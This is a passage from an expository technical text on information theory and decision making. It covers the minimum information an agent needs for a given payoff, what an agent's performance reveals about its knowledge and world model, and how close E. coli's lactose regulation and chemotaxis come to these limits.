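V(s) = Σ p(a|s) U(a,s), summed over the actions.

Starting from any guess at V and applying the two equations repeatedly gives the values for that strategy.

| Cells | Value if always staking one | Best stake | Value under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.123 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.308 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.585 | 1 | 0.64 |
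| Average | 0.338 | | 0.40 |

A strategy that ignores the colony's size must always stake one cell, because a one-cell colony has no other choice. This strategy earns 0.338 with 0 bits of information. The best strategy earns 0.40, and its actions carry 0.918 bits of information about the colony's size if the three sizes are equally likely.

But the sizes don't stay equally likely. Suppose a third of colonies start at each size and all follow the best strategy. Then 40% of those that start with one cell grow to two, and 60% of those that start with three shrink to two. Colonies with two cells therefore make half of all the decisions, the two stakes are equally common, and the actions carry 1 bit. If every colony starts with one cell, none ever has three, and the actions carry 0.86 bit. The amount of information in a strategy's actions depends on how much weight we give each state.

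Repetition also undermines the convexity argument that makes the minimum easy to find for a single decision. That argument requires a blend of two strategies to earn a payoff between theirs. Suppose an agent stands in the middle of a row of five cells, with food in both end cells. It reaches food in two steps if it always goes left or always goes right. If it tosses a coin before every step, it needs four steps on average, because it often turns back. Tossing the coin once and sticking to the result would take two steps, but the agent would have to remember which way it chose.

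### Alternating between values and strategies

Polani and colleagues handle the changing payoffs by alternating between two calculations. They start with a strategy and calculate its values, which give a payoff for each action in each state. They then hold these payoffs fixed and use the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, as for a single decision, to find the strategy with the best trade-off at a chosen β. The new strategy has different values, so they repeat both steps until the values stop changing.

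In the four-cell game, suppose we start with the strategy of always staking one cell and set β very high. A colony with two cells should then stake both, which has a value of 0.4, compared with 0.308 for staking one. With three cells, staking one is still best, at 0.585, compared with 0.474 for staking two and 0.4 for staking all three. The new strategy raises the values for one, two and three cells to 0.16, 0.40 and 0.64, and another round changes nothing.

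When the agent must earn the maximum, it is safer to find the optimal payoffs first, with dynamic programming, and then search for the least information. For lower payoffs, the two calculations depend on each other. Polani and colleagues found that the method seemed to converge to a single solution in every example they tried, but they had no proof that it always does. The guarantees for Blahut-Arimoto assume a fixed table of payoffs, but here the table changes with the strategy.

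Even when the algorithm settles on a strategy, that strategy is only the best trade-off for the payoffs it produces. The algorithm evaluates a change of action in one state without counting how the change would alter payoffs in the states that lead there. Another strategy might therefore earn as much with less information.

The method also assumes that all states are equally likely, whatever the strategy. Polani and colleagues note that colonies founded by a single cell would need different probabilities.

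### The colony game

In the full game, which has a threshold of 100 cells, a fixed proportion of the unstaked cells dies at each step. If this decay rate is d, a colony of s cells that stakes a of them then has (1 − d)(s − a) + 2a cells with probability 0.4, and (1 − d)(s − a) with probability 0.6. The colony has to take some risk, because it can grow only by staking cells.

Decay makes the choice of stake harder. With 60 cells and no decay, a stake of 40 is enough to reach 100 in one step, and failure leaves 20 cells. If half of the unstaked cells die, the colony has to stake 47 to reach 100, and failure leaves only about six.

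| Decay rate | Strategy | Probability of success, averaged over sizes | Information about size, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Best | 0.40 | 3.70 |
| 0.1 | Best | 0.35 | 5.36 |
| 0.5 | Best | 0.28 | 4.84 |
| 0.5 | β = 100 | 0.27 | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | Almost blind | 0.20 | Almost 0 |

The entropy of 100 equally likely colony sizes is 6.64 bits. At a decay rate of 0.1, the best strategy uses about four-fifths of this information. Without decay, the agent needs to distinguish fewer sizes.

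Most of this detail hardly affects success. At a decay rate of 0.5, accepting a probability of success about 0.01 lower reduces the information needed by 64%, from 4.84 to 1.73 bits. Those 1.73 bits raise the probability by about 0.07 over the almost blind strategy. The colony can therefore do nearly as well with a rough idea of its size, although someone who looked only at the best strategy would conclude that it has to monitor its size closely.

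The game treats the colony as one agent. Polani and colleagues point out that this isn't equivalent to having the cells decide separately. Cells that decided separately would also have to share what they knew.

### Information over a whole sequence

The colony figures are averages per decision, which can be misleading when the agent controls how many decisions it makes. Suppose an agent in the ten-box task knows where the treasure is and can pause as often as it likes without penalty. If it pauses 99% of the time, its actions carry only 0.033 bit per step. But it takes 100 steps on average to open a box, so it still uses 3.32 bits to find the treasure.

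Tishby and Polani, in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, therefore add up the information over the agent's whole future. Their quantity, information-to-go, compares the future that follows from a given state and action with what someone would expect who knew only some general frequencies. Writing it as J(s,a), with s' and a' for the next state and action, it obeys a recursion like the one for values:

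J(s,a) = average of {log₂[p(s'|s,a)/q(s')] + log₂[p(a'|s')/q(a')] + J(s',a')}.

Here q(s') gives every state the same probability, and q(a') is how often the strategy would take each action if all states were equally likely. The first term is the environment's response, which measures how much the agent's action narrows down the next state. The second is the agent's decision information, which measures how much its next action differs from its usual mixture of actions. The third covers everything after that action.

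The two parts can differ greatly. Suppose an agent walks along a corridor of eight cells to a goal in the last one, always stepping right. Its decision information is zero because it does the same thing in every cell and never needs to know where it is. But each step determines the next cell exactly, which adds log₂ 8 = 3 bits. From the first cell, the information-to-go over the seven steps to the goal is therefore 21 bits.

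Tishby and Polani combine this quantity with reward in what they call the free energy, after a similar expression in physics:

F(s,a) = J(s,a) − β U(a,s).

With J measured in nats, the best strategy again has an exponential form:

p(a|s) = q(a) exp[−F(s,a)] / Z(s).

An action becomes more likely if it leads to more reward, and less likely if it commits the agent to a future that takes more information to specify. Tishby and Polani find the strategy by updating F, p(a|s) and q(a) in turn. They found that the updates converged to a single strategy at every finite β they tried, but left the proof for later work.

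In a maze used to test the method, the agent starts in the bottom left corner and loses 1 point per step until it reaches the top right. At low β, it moves almost at random, which requires little information but takes many steps to reach the goal. As β rises, its movements become more precise and its route shorter. At very high β, it takes a shortest route, and if there are several, it chooses the one with the least information-to-go. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats all shortest routes as equally good.

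Unlike relevant information, which covers only the agent's own choices, averaged over single decisions, information-to-go covers a whole sequence and includes the environment's responses. Archer and colleagues note that when the outcome of every action is certain, the environment's response adds the same amount at every step, so minimising information-to-go favours short routes regardless of reward. This happens only if the count stops at the goal, because the outcome of resting there is just as certain and would keep adding the same amount.

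Archer and colleagues keep only the agent's part, which they call Decision Information. They also include the agent's first choice, which is taken as given in information-to-go. Instead of treating states as equally likely, they use how often the agent is actually in each state before it reaches the goal. In the four-cell colony game, this means using 1 bit instead of 0.918.

### What memory saves

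All these measures assume that the agent chooses each action from the current state alone. An agent that remembers its last action may need less new information. Suppose an agent must always match a lamp, which is equally likely to be on or off but has a one-in-ten chance of changing between decisions. An agent without memory needs 1 bit for each decision, while one that remembers its last action already knows the lamp's previous state and needs only 0.47 bit to find out whether it has changed.

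Directed information, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990, makes this correction. It adds up the mutual information between each state and action, given all earlier actions. *Hierarchical Behaviours*, by Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv, applies it to an agent walking through a grid to a fixed goal. Without memory, the agent needs at least 1.27 bits per step to act optimally. When it could remember one step, the best strategy they found averaged 1.20 bits per step, with 1.32 on the first step of each pair and 1.08 on the second. To get this small saving, the agent has to take in more information on the first step.

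Splitting the agent's decision into two levels, with a general choice guiding the exact move, raised the total information used to 1.81 bits, but neither level had to handle more than 0.98 bits. Dividing a decision can therefore help an agent whose parts have limited capacity, even if the whole agent uses more information.

Finding the minimum is harder when the agent has memory. Tanaka, Sandberg and Skoglund (2017), in *Transfer-Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, penalize the agent for a variant of directed information. Their algorithm works forwards in time to find how often each state occurs, then backwards to find the values, and repeats. With a single decision it becomes the ordinary Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. They show that it converges, but the problem isn't convex, so convergence doesn't guarantee the best solution. He, Charalambous and Stavrou (2025), in *Rollout-Based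 Approximate Dynamic Programming for MDPs with Information-Theoretic Constraints*, argue that the algorithm has trouble reaching even a local optimum.

He and colleagues instead limit the average cost at every step and minimise the directed information. They track what an onlooker who had seen only the agent's past actions would believe about the state. For any one belief, the problem at each step is convex, and an alternating calculation solves it. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so they use a grid of representative ones.

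In their example, an agent tries to match one of two states for 100 steps, and its own actions affect how often the state changes. The method plans beforehand over a horizon of five steps, then improves the plan as it goes. It found strategies that use less information than those from their earlier method. They also prove that the improvement step never makes the plan worse. The result is still only an approximation of the minimum information over all 100 steps.

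### Information about the goal

An agent that acts repeatedly may also pursue different goals at different times, and then it needs to keep track of its current goal as well as its surroundings. Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010), in *What do You Want to do Today?*, define relevant goal information as the least mutual information between goal and action, given the state, that allows a required payoff:

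min I(G;A|S), over all strategies p(a|s,g) that earn the required payoff.

Suppose an agent stands halfway along the bottom wall of an open room, and its goal is equally likely to be the top left or the top right corner. It can move only up, down, left or right. Going up is part of a shortest route to either corner, so the agent can walk to the top wall without using any information about its goal. It needs 1 bit only when it gets there, to choose between left and right.

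Van Dijk and colleagues calculated how much goal information an agent needs in a grid with six rooms, where any cell inside a room could be the goal. With half the information needed for the best performance, the agent still achieved close to 90% of that performance. Cells in the middle of the grid required the most information because the goal could lie in any direction, whereas from remote cells it usually lay in the same direction. Doorways often required less than the cells beside them because only two moves are useful there.

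The agent needed the most information about its goal in front of doorways, especially where routes to different doors crossed. An agent that limits its use of goal information puts off choosing between rooms until it reaches such a crossing, so it is more likely to still be on a good route if its goal changes on the way. Van Dijk and colleagues compare this to least-commitment planning, which programmers usually have to build in deliberately. Delay can be dangerous, as when a driver turns at the last moment, but the agent would avoid such delays if its payoff reflected the danger.

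The same behaviour hides the agent's intentions, because I(G;A|S) is also how much an onlooker who knows the agent's situation learns about the goal from its action. *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (2025) studies the opposite case, in which actions should convey as much as possible. It calculates the maximum rate at which an agent can send a message through its actions while keeping its long-term average reward above a set level. Finding this maximum is a convex problem, unlike finding the minimum that Tanaka and colleagues looked for.

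Van Dijk and colleagues also measured how much of the goal information needed in each cell was new, meaning that the agent's recent actions hadn't depended on it. At doorways and corners, most of it was new. Outside a room, for example, the agent needs to know whether its goal is inside. Once it enters, it needs to know where in the room the goal is. They propose defining a sub-goal as a point where the agent starts to use a new part of the information about its goal. Other methods of dividing a task usually rely on a designer's idea of what makes a good sub-goal.

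### Distances between goals

Archer and colleagues used Decision Information to measure how far apart places are for an agent that tries to limit the information it uses. In a five-by-five grid, the shortest walk between a corner and the centre takes four steps in either direction. But an agent taking the shortest way needs 5.42 bits to get from the corner to the centre and only 1.42 bits to return. The return takes less information because the walls stop the agent at the corner, whereas it can easily overshoot the centre.

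Archer and colleagues then defined the distance to a goal as the expected number of steps plus the Decision Information divided by β. On a larger grid with diagonal moves, these distances match the ordinary map when β is 100. As β falls to 0.1, the corners move closer together, as if the map were wrapped around a ball. The effect depends on the payoffs. Hitting a wall wastes only one step for this agent, and they expect that a heavy penalty for collisions would push the corners further apart.

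With these distances, a detour can also be shorter than the direct route, which ordinary geometry rules out. In one example, the agent starts in the corner of a seven-by-seven grid and its goal is the cell next to it. Using information is penalised so heavily (β is 0.01) that the agent behaves almost identically everywhere. It nearly always moves either left or diagonally up and to the right, because a single mixture of moves has to work for as many cells as possible. In the corner, both moves run into a wall. The agent makes the move it needs less than 2% of the time, and the distance to the goal is 73.9. If it first heads for the cell diagonally next to the corner, using one strategy, and then for the goal, using another, the total is only 10.9.

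This saving of 85% is partly an artefact, because the calculation leaves out the information the agent needs to keep track of which of its two strategies it is following. Archer and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for switching, which might restore a weaker form of the rule. Detours can still be worthwhile in practice. In poor visibility, mountaineers sometimes aim well to one side of their destination until they reach a fence or cliff, then follow it. The route is longer, but they don't need to know exactly where they are.

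### Learning when information has a price

The calculations so far assume that someone knows how actions change the state. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, adapted a standard learning algorithm so that an agent can economise on information without that knowledge. After each action, they deduct a charge from the agent's reward:

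charge = price × ln[p(a|s)/p(a)].

Here p(a) is a running average of how often the agent has recently taken each action. An action that is common in every state incurs a small penalty, while one that the agent reserves for particular states incurs a larger one. The weight on this penalty works like 1/β, so a larger weight makes the agent use less information. Because the penalty applies only in the states the agent visits, the method doesn't need to assume that all states are equally likely.

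Wu and Sims tested it on two navigation tasks. In one, the agent crosses a frozen lake with holes. In the other, it walks along a cliff, losing 1 point per step and 100 points if it steps off. In both tasks, agents whose actions carried more information about their position earned more. Even when using information was heavily penalized, agents still used it where a mistake would greatly reduce their reward, such as next to a hole or on the narrow path above the cliff. Wu and Sims interpret the information used in a state as a prediction of how long an agent will hesitate there, but they haven't yet compared it with human reaction times. Another strategy might earn as much as these learners did with less information.

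Sledge and Príncipe (2022), in *Adapting the Exploration Rate for Value-of-Information-Based Reinforcement Learning*, applied a similar limit on a much larger scale, using it to control how much an agent explores in more than 50 Game Boy games. A multiplier like β sets how tight the limit is, and their method adjusts it as the agent learns. They prove that the method finds the best strategy for the agent's current estimates of the payoffs and, given enough experience, a strategy that performs as well as possible. The second guarantee doesn't cover the least information needed for a lower payoff.

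Wu and Sims also changed the task during learning. Each agent trained in 20 versions of the lake or cliff, one after another, with the dangers in different places. When the penalty for using information was small, performance fell sharply after each change, because the agents had adapted closely to the previous version. With a larger penalty, performance fell less, but the agents did worse by the end of each version. With the largest penalties, performance sometimes improved after a change. Wu and Sims caution that this needn't mean the agents had learned something that carried over, since they were learning so slowly that they were still improving when the task changed.

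## What does good performance reveal about what an agent knows?

If we see an agent earn an average payoff of u, we can infer that its actions carry at least RI(u) bits about the state, because RI(u) is a minimum over all strategies. This holds whatever the agent is made of and however it acquired its strategy. For example, if an agent finds the treasure in half of its ten-box hunts, its actions carry at least 0.74 bit about the treasure's location.

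Poor performance is not evidence that an agent lacks information, even though good performance is evidence that it has some. For example, an agent that always opens the box after the one with the treasure has a hit rate of zero. The minimum information needed for that hit rate is 0 bits, but the agent's actions carry 3.32 bits about the treasure's location.

### What an observer must know

An observer needs the right payoff function to infer from an agent's performance how much it knows. When one of three doors hides a trap, an agent needs only 0.585 bit of information about the trap's location to always open a safe door. An observer who wrongly believes that only one door is safe would conclude from the same perfect record that the agent has at least 1.585 bits.

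The observer also needs to know the true probabilities of the states. In the two-box problem, a 90% hit rate implies at least 0.53 bit of information if the boxes are equally likely to hold the treasure, but only 0.41 bit if box 1 holds it 70% of the time.

Finally, u is an average, so a few successes are weak evidence of what an agent knows. If 1,000 blind agents each hunt ten times, we expect one or two of them to hit at least five times by luck. An observer who looked only at those agents would credit them with 0.74 bit that they don't have. A longer record is more reliable. If an agent hits 50 times in 100 hunts, its true hit rate is probably at least 40%, because a lower rate would produce 50 or more hits less than 3% of the time. The agent therefore probably has at least 0.45 bit.

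### What performance can't show

Suppose we replace the boxes with ten hollows in a rubber sheet, and the treasure's weight makes its hollow the deepest. A marble rolling across the sheet always comes to rest beside the treasure. Its final position therefore carries all 3.32 bits about the treasure's location, even though the marble has no memory and no map of the sheet.

An agent's performance sets a minimum on how much information it holds about the state when it acts. If the state can affect the action only through the agent's internal condition, that condition must carry at least as many bits about the state as the action does, because processing can't add information about the state. But the agent may lose those bits a moment later, and we also can't tell from its score whether it organises them into a model of its surroundings or understands anything.

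### The Touchette-Lloyd theorem

A theorem from control theory makes a similar inference for agents whose aim is to make a system more predictable, as when a controller steadies a machine. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, stated it, and Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gave a fuller proof. If S is the state before the agent acts and S' the state afterwards, then

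H(S) − H(S') ≤ B + I(S;A).

The left-hand side is the entropy reduction that the agent achieves. B is the largest reduction that any blind agent could achieve with the same actions, starting from any distribution of states. I(S;A) is the mutual information between the initial state and the action. Each bit of reduction beyond B therefore requires at least one bit of this information.

To prove this, consider only the cases in which the agent takes one particular action, a. The initial states in these cases have their own distribution, p(s|a). Since the agent does the same thing in all of them, it has the same effect as a blind agent that starts from p(s|a), and can't reduce the entropy by more than B:

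H(S|a) − H(S'|a) ≤ B.

Averaging over the actions gives H(S|A) − H(S'|A) ≤ B. An observer who doesn't know the action is at least as uncertain about the final state, on average, as one who does. H(S') is therefore at least H(S'|A), which is at least H(S|A) − B. Subtracting this from H(S) gives

H(S) − H(S') ≤ B + H(S) − H(S|A) = B + I(S;A).

B has to cover every starting distribution because p(s|a) can differ greatly from p(s).

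The five-digit guessing game shows how much the theorem can reveal. As before, the computer prints 00000 if the player's string matches its own, and prints its own string otherwise. Suppose the player sees the first few digits, copies them and enters 1 for the rest. With one digit visible, the player enters 01111 or 11111. The computer then prints 00000 with probability 3/32 and each of 29 other strings with probability 1/32, so the printout's entropy is 4.85 bits.

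To find B, suppose the computer picks only between 00000 and 11111, with equal probability. A blind player who enters 11111 makes the computer print 00000 every time, which removes 1 bit. No blind player can remove more, because entering a string can only merge that string with 00000.

| Digits seen, equal to I(S;A) in bits | Entropy of printout, bits | Minimum information from the theorem, bits | Match rate | RI for that match rate, bits |
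|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0 | 1/32 | 0 |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0 | 1/16 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0 | 1/8 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.52 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

With four digits visible, the theorem would allow a reduction of 1 + 4 = 5 bits, but the player achieves only 2.17. Suppose the player sees 1011 and enters 10111. The computer's string was either 10110 or 10111, so it prints either 10110 or 00000. The player's uncertainty is 1 bit both before and after, although B allows for removing a whole bit. Such shortfalls account for 0.94 bit of the gap on average. The other 1.89 bits arise because the printout often reveals the player's entry, a link between the action and the final state that the proof leaves out. If the printout is 10110, for example, the player must have entered 10111.

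An observer can get a better minimum by changing the starting distribution. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the player who sees four digits always matches and removes all 4 bits of entropy. The theorem then implies at least 3 bits of information, although the true figure is 4.

Some systems reach the limit exactly. Touchette and Lloyd describe a controller that can leave a binary digit alone or flip it. If the digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, a blind controller can't make it more predictable, so B is zero. A controller that sees the digit can always set it to 0, which removes 1 bit of entropy using 1 bit of information. If its sensor is wrong 10% of the time, both figures drop to 0.53 bit.

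B can be negative. In a chaotic system, small differences in the initial state grow at every step, and every available action may increase the entropy. If the best action adds half a bit of entropy per step, a controller needs at least half a bit of information per step to keep the entropy constant.

The theorem differs from relevant information in its goal and baseline. It measures performance by entropy, which doesn't depend on which outcome occurs, so a player who made the computer print 11111 every time would do as well as one who made it print 00000. Relevant information uses a payoff, which can favour one outcome over another, and it is the exact minimum for the actual distribution of states. The theorem's baseline would be useless for an average payoff because it allows any starting distribution. In the ten-box task, we could choose one in which the treasure is always in box 1. A blind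 agent could then earn the maximum of 1, so no agent could beat the baseline.

### What an optimal policy reveals about its environment

An agent's behaviour can also reveal how its environment works. With n states and m actions, learning which deterministic policy is optimal provides n log₂ m bits about the transition probabilities, which specify how actions move the environment between states. Harwood and colleagues prove this by showing that every policy is equally likely to be optimal and that ties almost never happen.

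Suppose that in some state one policy presses a red button and another presses a blue one. We can turn any environment where the red-button policy is optimal into a new one by swapping the effects of the two buttons, and doing the same for the two policies' actions in every other state where they differ. The blue-button policy now moves between states exactly as the red-button policy did before, so it earns the same rewards and is optimal in the new environment. Swapping again restores the original environment, so each environment where the red-button policy is optimal is paired with exactly one where the blue-button policy is optimal.

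If the observer's prior treats all actions alike, both environments in each pair have the same prior probability. The two policies are therefore equally likely to be optimal, and so are any other two policies.

To rule out ties, Harwood and colleagues show that the difference in reward between two policies is a smooth, real analytic function of the transition probabilities. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. They construct an environment in which the two policies earn different rewards, so the difference isn't zero everywhere. An environment drawn at random therefore has a single best policy with probability 1.

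With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰ or 1,048,576 policies. Each is equally likely to be optimal, so learning which one is optimal gives 10 × log₂ 4 = 20 bits. This is only partial knowledge of the environment, which has 360 independent transition probabilities. Specifying even one of them exactly would take infinitely many bits.

These 20 bits are about the dynamics, not the current state. An observer who sees a single action learns at most 2 bits about the current state, because there are only four actions. To get the full 20 bits about the dynamics, the observer must know what the policy does in all ten states.

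The result holds for any reward that depends only on the state and isn't the same everywhere, whether the agent maximises its total over a limited time, a discounted total or a long-run average. If the agent acts only once, it must have some chance of starting in each state. The result doesn't cover goals that call for particular actions, and it depends on the prior. For example, an observer who is already sure that one action is best everywhere learns nothing from seeing an agent take it. Under any prior, learning an optimal policy can reveal at most n log₂ m bits, because there are only mⁿ policies. The uniform prior gives zero probability to deterministic environments, such as grid worlds where each move has only one possible outcome. Several routes are often equally good in these environments.

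### Policies that are almost optimal

We can compare this figure with relevant information by treating the environment's transition probabilities as the state and the agent's whole policy as its action. At the maximum payoff, the mutual information between the two equals the minimum needed to earn that payoff. This is because almost every environment has only one optimal policy, so an agent that must earn the maximum has to use that policy and needs all 20 bits.

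The minimum can drop below 20 bits if slightly worse policies are allowed. Harwood and colleagues leave open what happens for policies within a margin δ of the optimum, but convexity gives a partial answer. By the swapping argument, every fixed policy earns the same average payoff across environments. An agent that uses the optimal policy in 90% of environments and a random one in the rest therefore gets 90% of the way from this baseline to the maximum payoff. Its policy carries at most 18 bits about the environment, so the minimum for that payoff is at most 18 bits.

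The true minimum can be much lower. Suppose, for example, that there are two states, only one of which gives a reward, and the agent starts in either with equal probability and acts once. In each state, each of two actions leads to the rewarding state with a probability drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Always choosing the better action earns 2/3 on average and requires 2 bits of information.

| Average reward, as a share of the maximum | Minimum information about the environment, bits |
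|---|---|
| 100% | 2 |
| 99.75% | 1.70 |
| 99% | 1.42 |

These figures come from the exponential solution. Giving up a quarter of one percent of the reward reduces the information needed by 15%, because two actions are often almost equally good and confusing them loses little reward. Near the maximum reward, the reduction in information grows roughly with the square root of the reward given up, so giving up four times as much reward saves about twice as much information.

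This calculation covers one small environment and an average over the prior. Near-ties probably make the last few bits dispensable in larger environments too, but the proof for optimal policies doesn't establish how many bits. What an observer can infer about an agent's knowledge shrinks quickly as performance falls below the maximum. In this example, if the observer knows only that the agent earns 99% of the maximum, the agent's policy might carry as little as 1.42 bits about the environment.

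### Agents that succeed at many goals

An agent that pursues a single goal may reveal little about its environment's dynamics through its choices. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent that succeeds at enough different goals must reveal most of the dynamics, and they show how to extract a world model from its choices. The term "world model" is ambiguous, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes. Richens and colleagues use it to mean an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities.

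The method uses a bet. Suppose an observer wants to know how often pulling a lever opens a gate. The agent must step left or right, then pull the lever 100 times. If it steps left, it succeeds if the gate opens at most k times, and if it steps right, it succeeds if the gate opens more than k times. If the gate opens 30% of the time, a competent agent steps right when k is 20 and left when k is 40. The observer tries different values of k to find where the agent switches, and uses that point to estimate the probability.

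The accuracy depends on how long and how well the agent can pursue a goal. Suppose it can handle goals with up to n steps in sequence, and always succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. For a transition with true probability P, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 for goals of up to 100 steps and 0.02 for goals of up to 1,000 steps. Even an agent that often fails must reflect the dynamics accurately if it can pursue long enough goals.

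Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes gives no bound on any transition probability. Its policy can still carry information about those probabilities, as in the example with a single action, where the optimal policy carries 2 bits. Learning that one action is better than another makes some values of each probability more likely but rules none out. In the example, it raises the expected probability for the better action from 1/2 to 2/3, but the true value could still be anywhere from 0 to 1.

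They tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and their error fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. By comparison, a single optimal policy in an environment of this size carries 46 bits about the dynamics, which are specified by 1,900 independent probabilities.

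The original theorem covers agents that never randomise and always see the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that randomise and to environments they see only partly. The extended theorem also requires success at far fewer goals.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the guarantee for every goal with one for average performance. The argument again uses bets. If the better side of a bet wins 75% of the time, an agent that achieves 90% of the best possible win rate can choose the worse side at most 15% of the time, so its choices reveal which side is better. If the better side wins only 51% of the time, an agent can reach 90% while always choosing the worse side. Good performance therefore shows only that the agent knows the distinctions that substantially affect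 its success on the goals tested.

Changing an agent's environment can test more of what it knows than changing its goal. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that are told of a change in their environment and adapt to it. If an agent does this well for a broad enough set of changes, its choices determine an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that affect its payoff. Transition probabilities alone may not determine such a model. For example, if two things always change together, the probabilities may not show which causes the other.

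Richens and colleagues caution that their theorem concerns what the policy encodes. It doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. They also criticise the older good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), often summed up as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". They read it as proving only that the best regulator follows a deterministic policy, which may be to do the same thing in every state, as a blind agent does.

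### When performance requires memory

In some tasks, an observer can infer from an agent's performance that it has stored information. Suppose two buildings have junctions that look identical to the agent, but the exit is to the left in one and to the right in the other, and only a sign at the entrance shows which building it is. If the buildings are equally likely and the agent turns toward the exit 90% of the time, its memory must carry at least 0.53 bit about which building it is in.

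Suppose two environments require different actions in the same state, and any successful agent is likely to pass through that state. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an agent performs nearly optimally in both environments, its memory in that state must differ between them. Its memory need not differ if one action works well enough in both.

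Memories can differ and still contain very little information. An agent can leave either building by remembering only "left" or "right", and an observer who read that memory would learn nothing about the rest of the floor plan. Yamin and colleagues show that someone could reconstruct the local dynamics from an agent's memory if the memory held enough information to predict how well each action would serve a wide range of one-step goals. That condition is an extra assumption, because success at the original task doesn't guarantee it.

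## How close do cells, people and simulated agents come to the minimum?

To find out how close an agent comes to the minimum information for its payoff, researchers have to measure how much information its actions carry. This only takes counting in a simulation, but it is much harder in a living cell. An early attempt to apply the idea to bacteria calculated the minimum information for each payoff but did not measure how close a cell comes to it.

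### Lactose and growth

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*) can feed on the milk sugar lactose if it makes the right proteins. Making them slows its growth, so the best amount depends on how much lactose is available. The state is the lactose concentration, the action is the amount of protein, and the payoff is the growth rate. Taylor and colleagues took the payoffs from Dekel and Alon's experimental estimates of how growth depends on lactose and protein. They assumed that low lactose concentrations are more common than high ones and computed the curve with the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. Other distributions of lactose concentration gave curves of roughly the same shape and scale, as long as they covered the range in which the best amount of protein changes.

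A cell that always made the ideal amount of the proteins would grow 1.6% faster on average than one with neither lactose nor the proteins. A cell can gain about 1 percentage point of that with almost no information about the lactose. One bit is enough for most of the rest, but the last 0.1 percentage points take well over one bit.

At the 1% point, the amount of protein could still vary widely from cell to cell, which Taylor and colleagues compare to a population hedging against different conditions. This variation does not account for the 1%, however. Performance here is measured by average growth rate, so a population in which every cell made the same well-chosen amount would do at least as well without any information.

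Near the top of the curve, a cell needs another half bit for every gene it has to control each time it halves the gap between its growth rate and the maximum. Because the ideal amount of protein varies continuously, the cell can never reach the maximum with a finite amount of information. In the ten-box task, by contrast, 3.32 bits are enough for a perfect score.

A cell that could only switch the proteins on or off would be limited to one bit and would lose around 0.1% of growth. Even a lineage that grows only 0.1% faster doubles its numbers relative to a rival every 1,000 generations. The loss would be larger for a nutrient the cell can't do without, since even unlimited lactose raised growth by only about 10% in Dekel and Alon's experiment. For an essential nutrient, Taylor and colleagues estimate that a second bit would add about 1% to growth, which would double the lineage's relative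 numbers every 100 generations.

Taylor and colleagues then compared these requirements with how much information gene regulation can carry. The amount of protein in a cell fluctuates even when conditions are constant, which limits how much information it can carry about anything. Estimates based on measured noise put the limit below three bits, and typically below two. The last part of the growth advantage takes more than one bit, so they conjecture that cells need nearly as much information as their regulation can carry. The conjecture compares a calculated requirement with a general limit, so it doesn't establish how much information a cell's proteins actually carry about lactose.

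They suggest finding that out by measuring growth and protein levels in single cells under varying conditions. These measurements would need careful interpretation because cells that happen to make the right amount of protein multiply faster. A later snapshot of the population would therefore show protein levels that match the lactose even if no cell had sensed it.

### Bacteria that climb gradients

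*E. coli* also swims towards food, a behaviour called chemotaxis. It moves in straight runs of about a second, separated by tumbles that point it in a new, mostly random direction. It can't steer, but it delays the next tumble when the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising. Runs up the gradient therefore last slightly longer, and the cell drifts that way. In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) treated the speed of this drift as the payoff and compared the drift of real cells with the fastest their information allows.

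Ordinary mutual information doesn't work as a measure here. A swimming cell is always deciding whether to tumble, so the relevant quantity is a rate in bits per second, not the information in a single choice. More seriously, the cell's movement produces the changes it senses. Even for a mutant that senses nothing and tumbles at random, the concentration rises while it happens to run up the gradient, and the rise usually slows or stops when it tumbles. The mutant's behaviour therefore shares information with the concentrations it meets, but this doesn't help it climb.

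Transfer entropy separates the two directions of influence. From signal to behaviour, it is the information that past signals give about the next action, beyond what past actions already give:

transfer entropy = I(past signals; next action | past actions).

The transfer entropy from signal to behaviour is zero for the mutant, because the concentrations it has encountered don't help predict its next tumble. It is also zero for the sensorless robot in the two-cell corridor, because the robot's last step already determines its next one. The total rate of mutual information is the sum of the transfer entropies in the two directions. Mattingly and colleagues kept only the transfer entropy from signal to behaviour, which a cell needs to climb a gradient.

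Transfer entropy could still reflect a common cause, such as a clock that affects both signal and behaviour. This is less of a worry in a steady gradient, because the signal there comes entirely from the cell's own movement.

### The speed limit

The limit comes from comparing how drift and information grow as a cell responds more strongly. Let x be the cosine of the angle between the cell's direction and the gradient, so x is 1 when the cell swims straight up the gradient and −1 when it swims straight down. Mattingly and colleagues show that the best response depends only on how fast the concentration is currently changing, which in a steady gradient is proportional to x. In a shallow gradient, we can write the tumble rate as k(1 − εx), where k is the usual rate and ε is the strength of the response.

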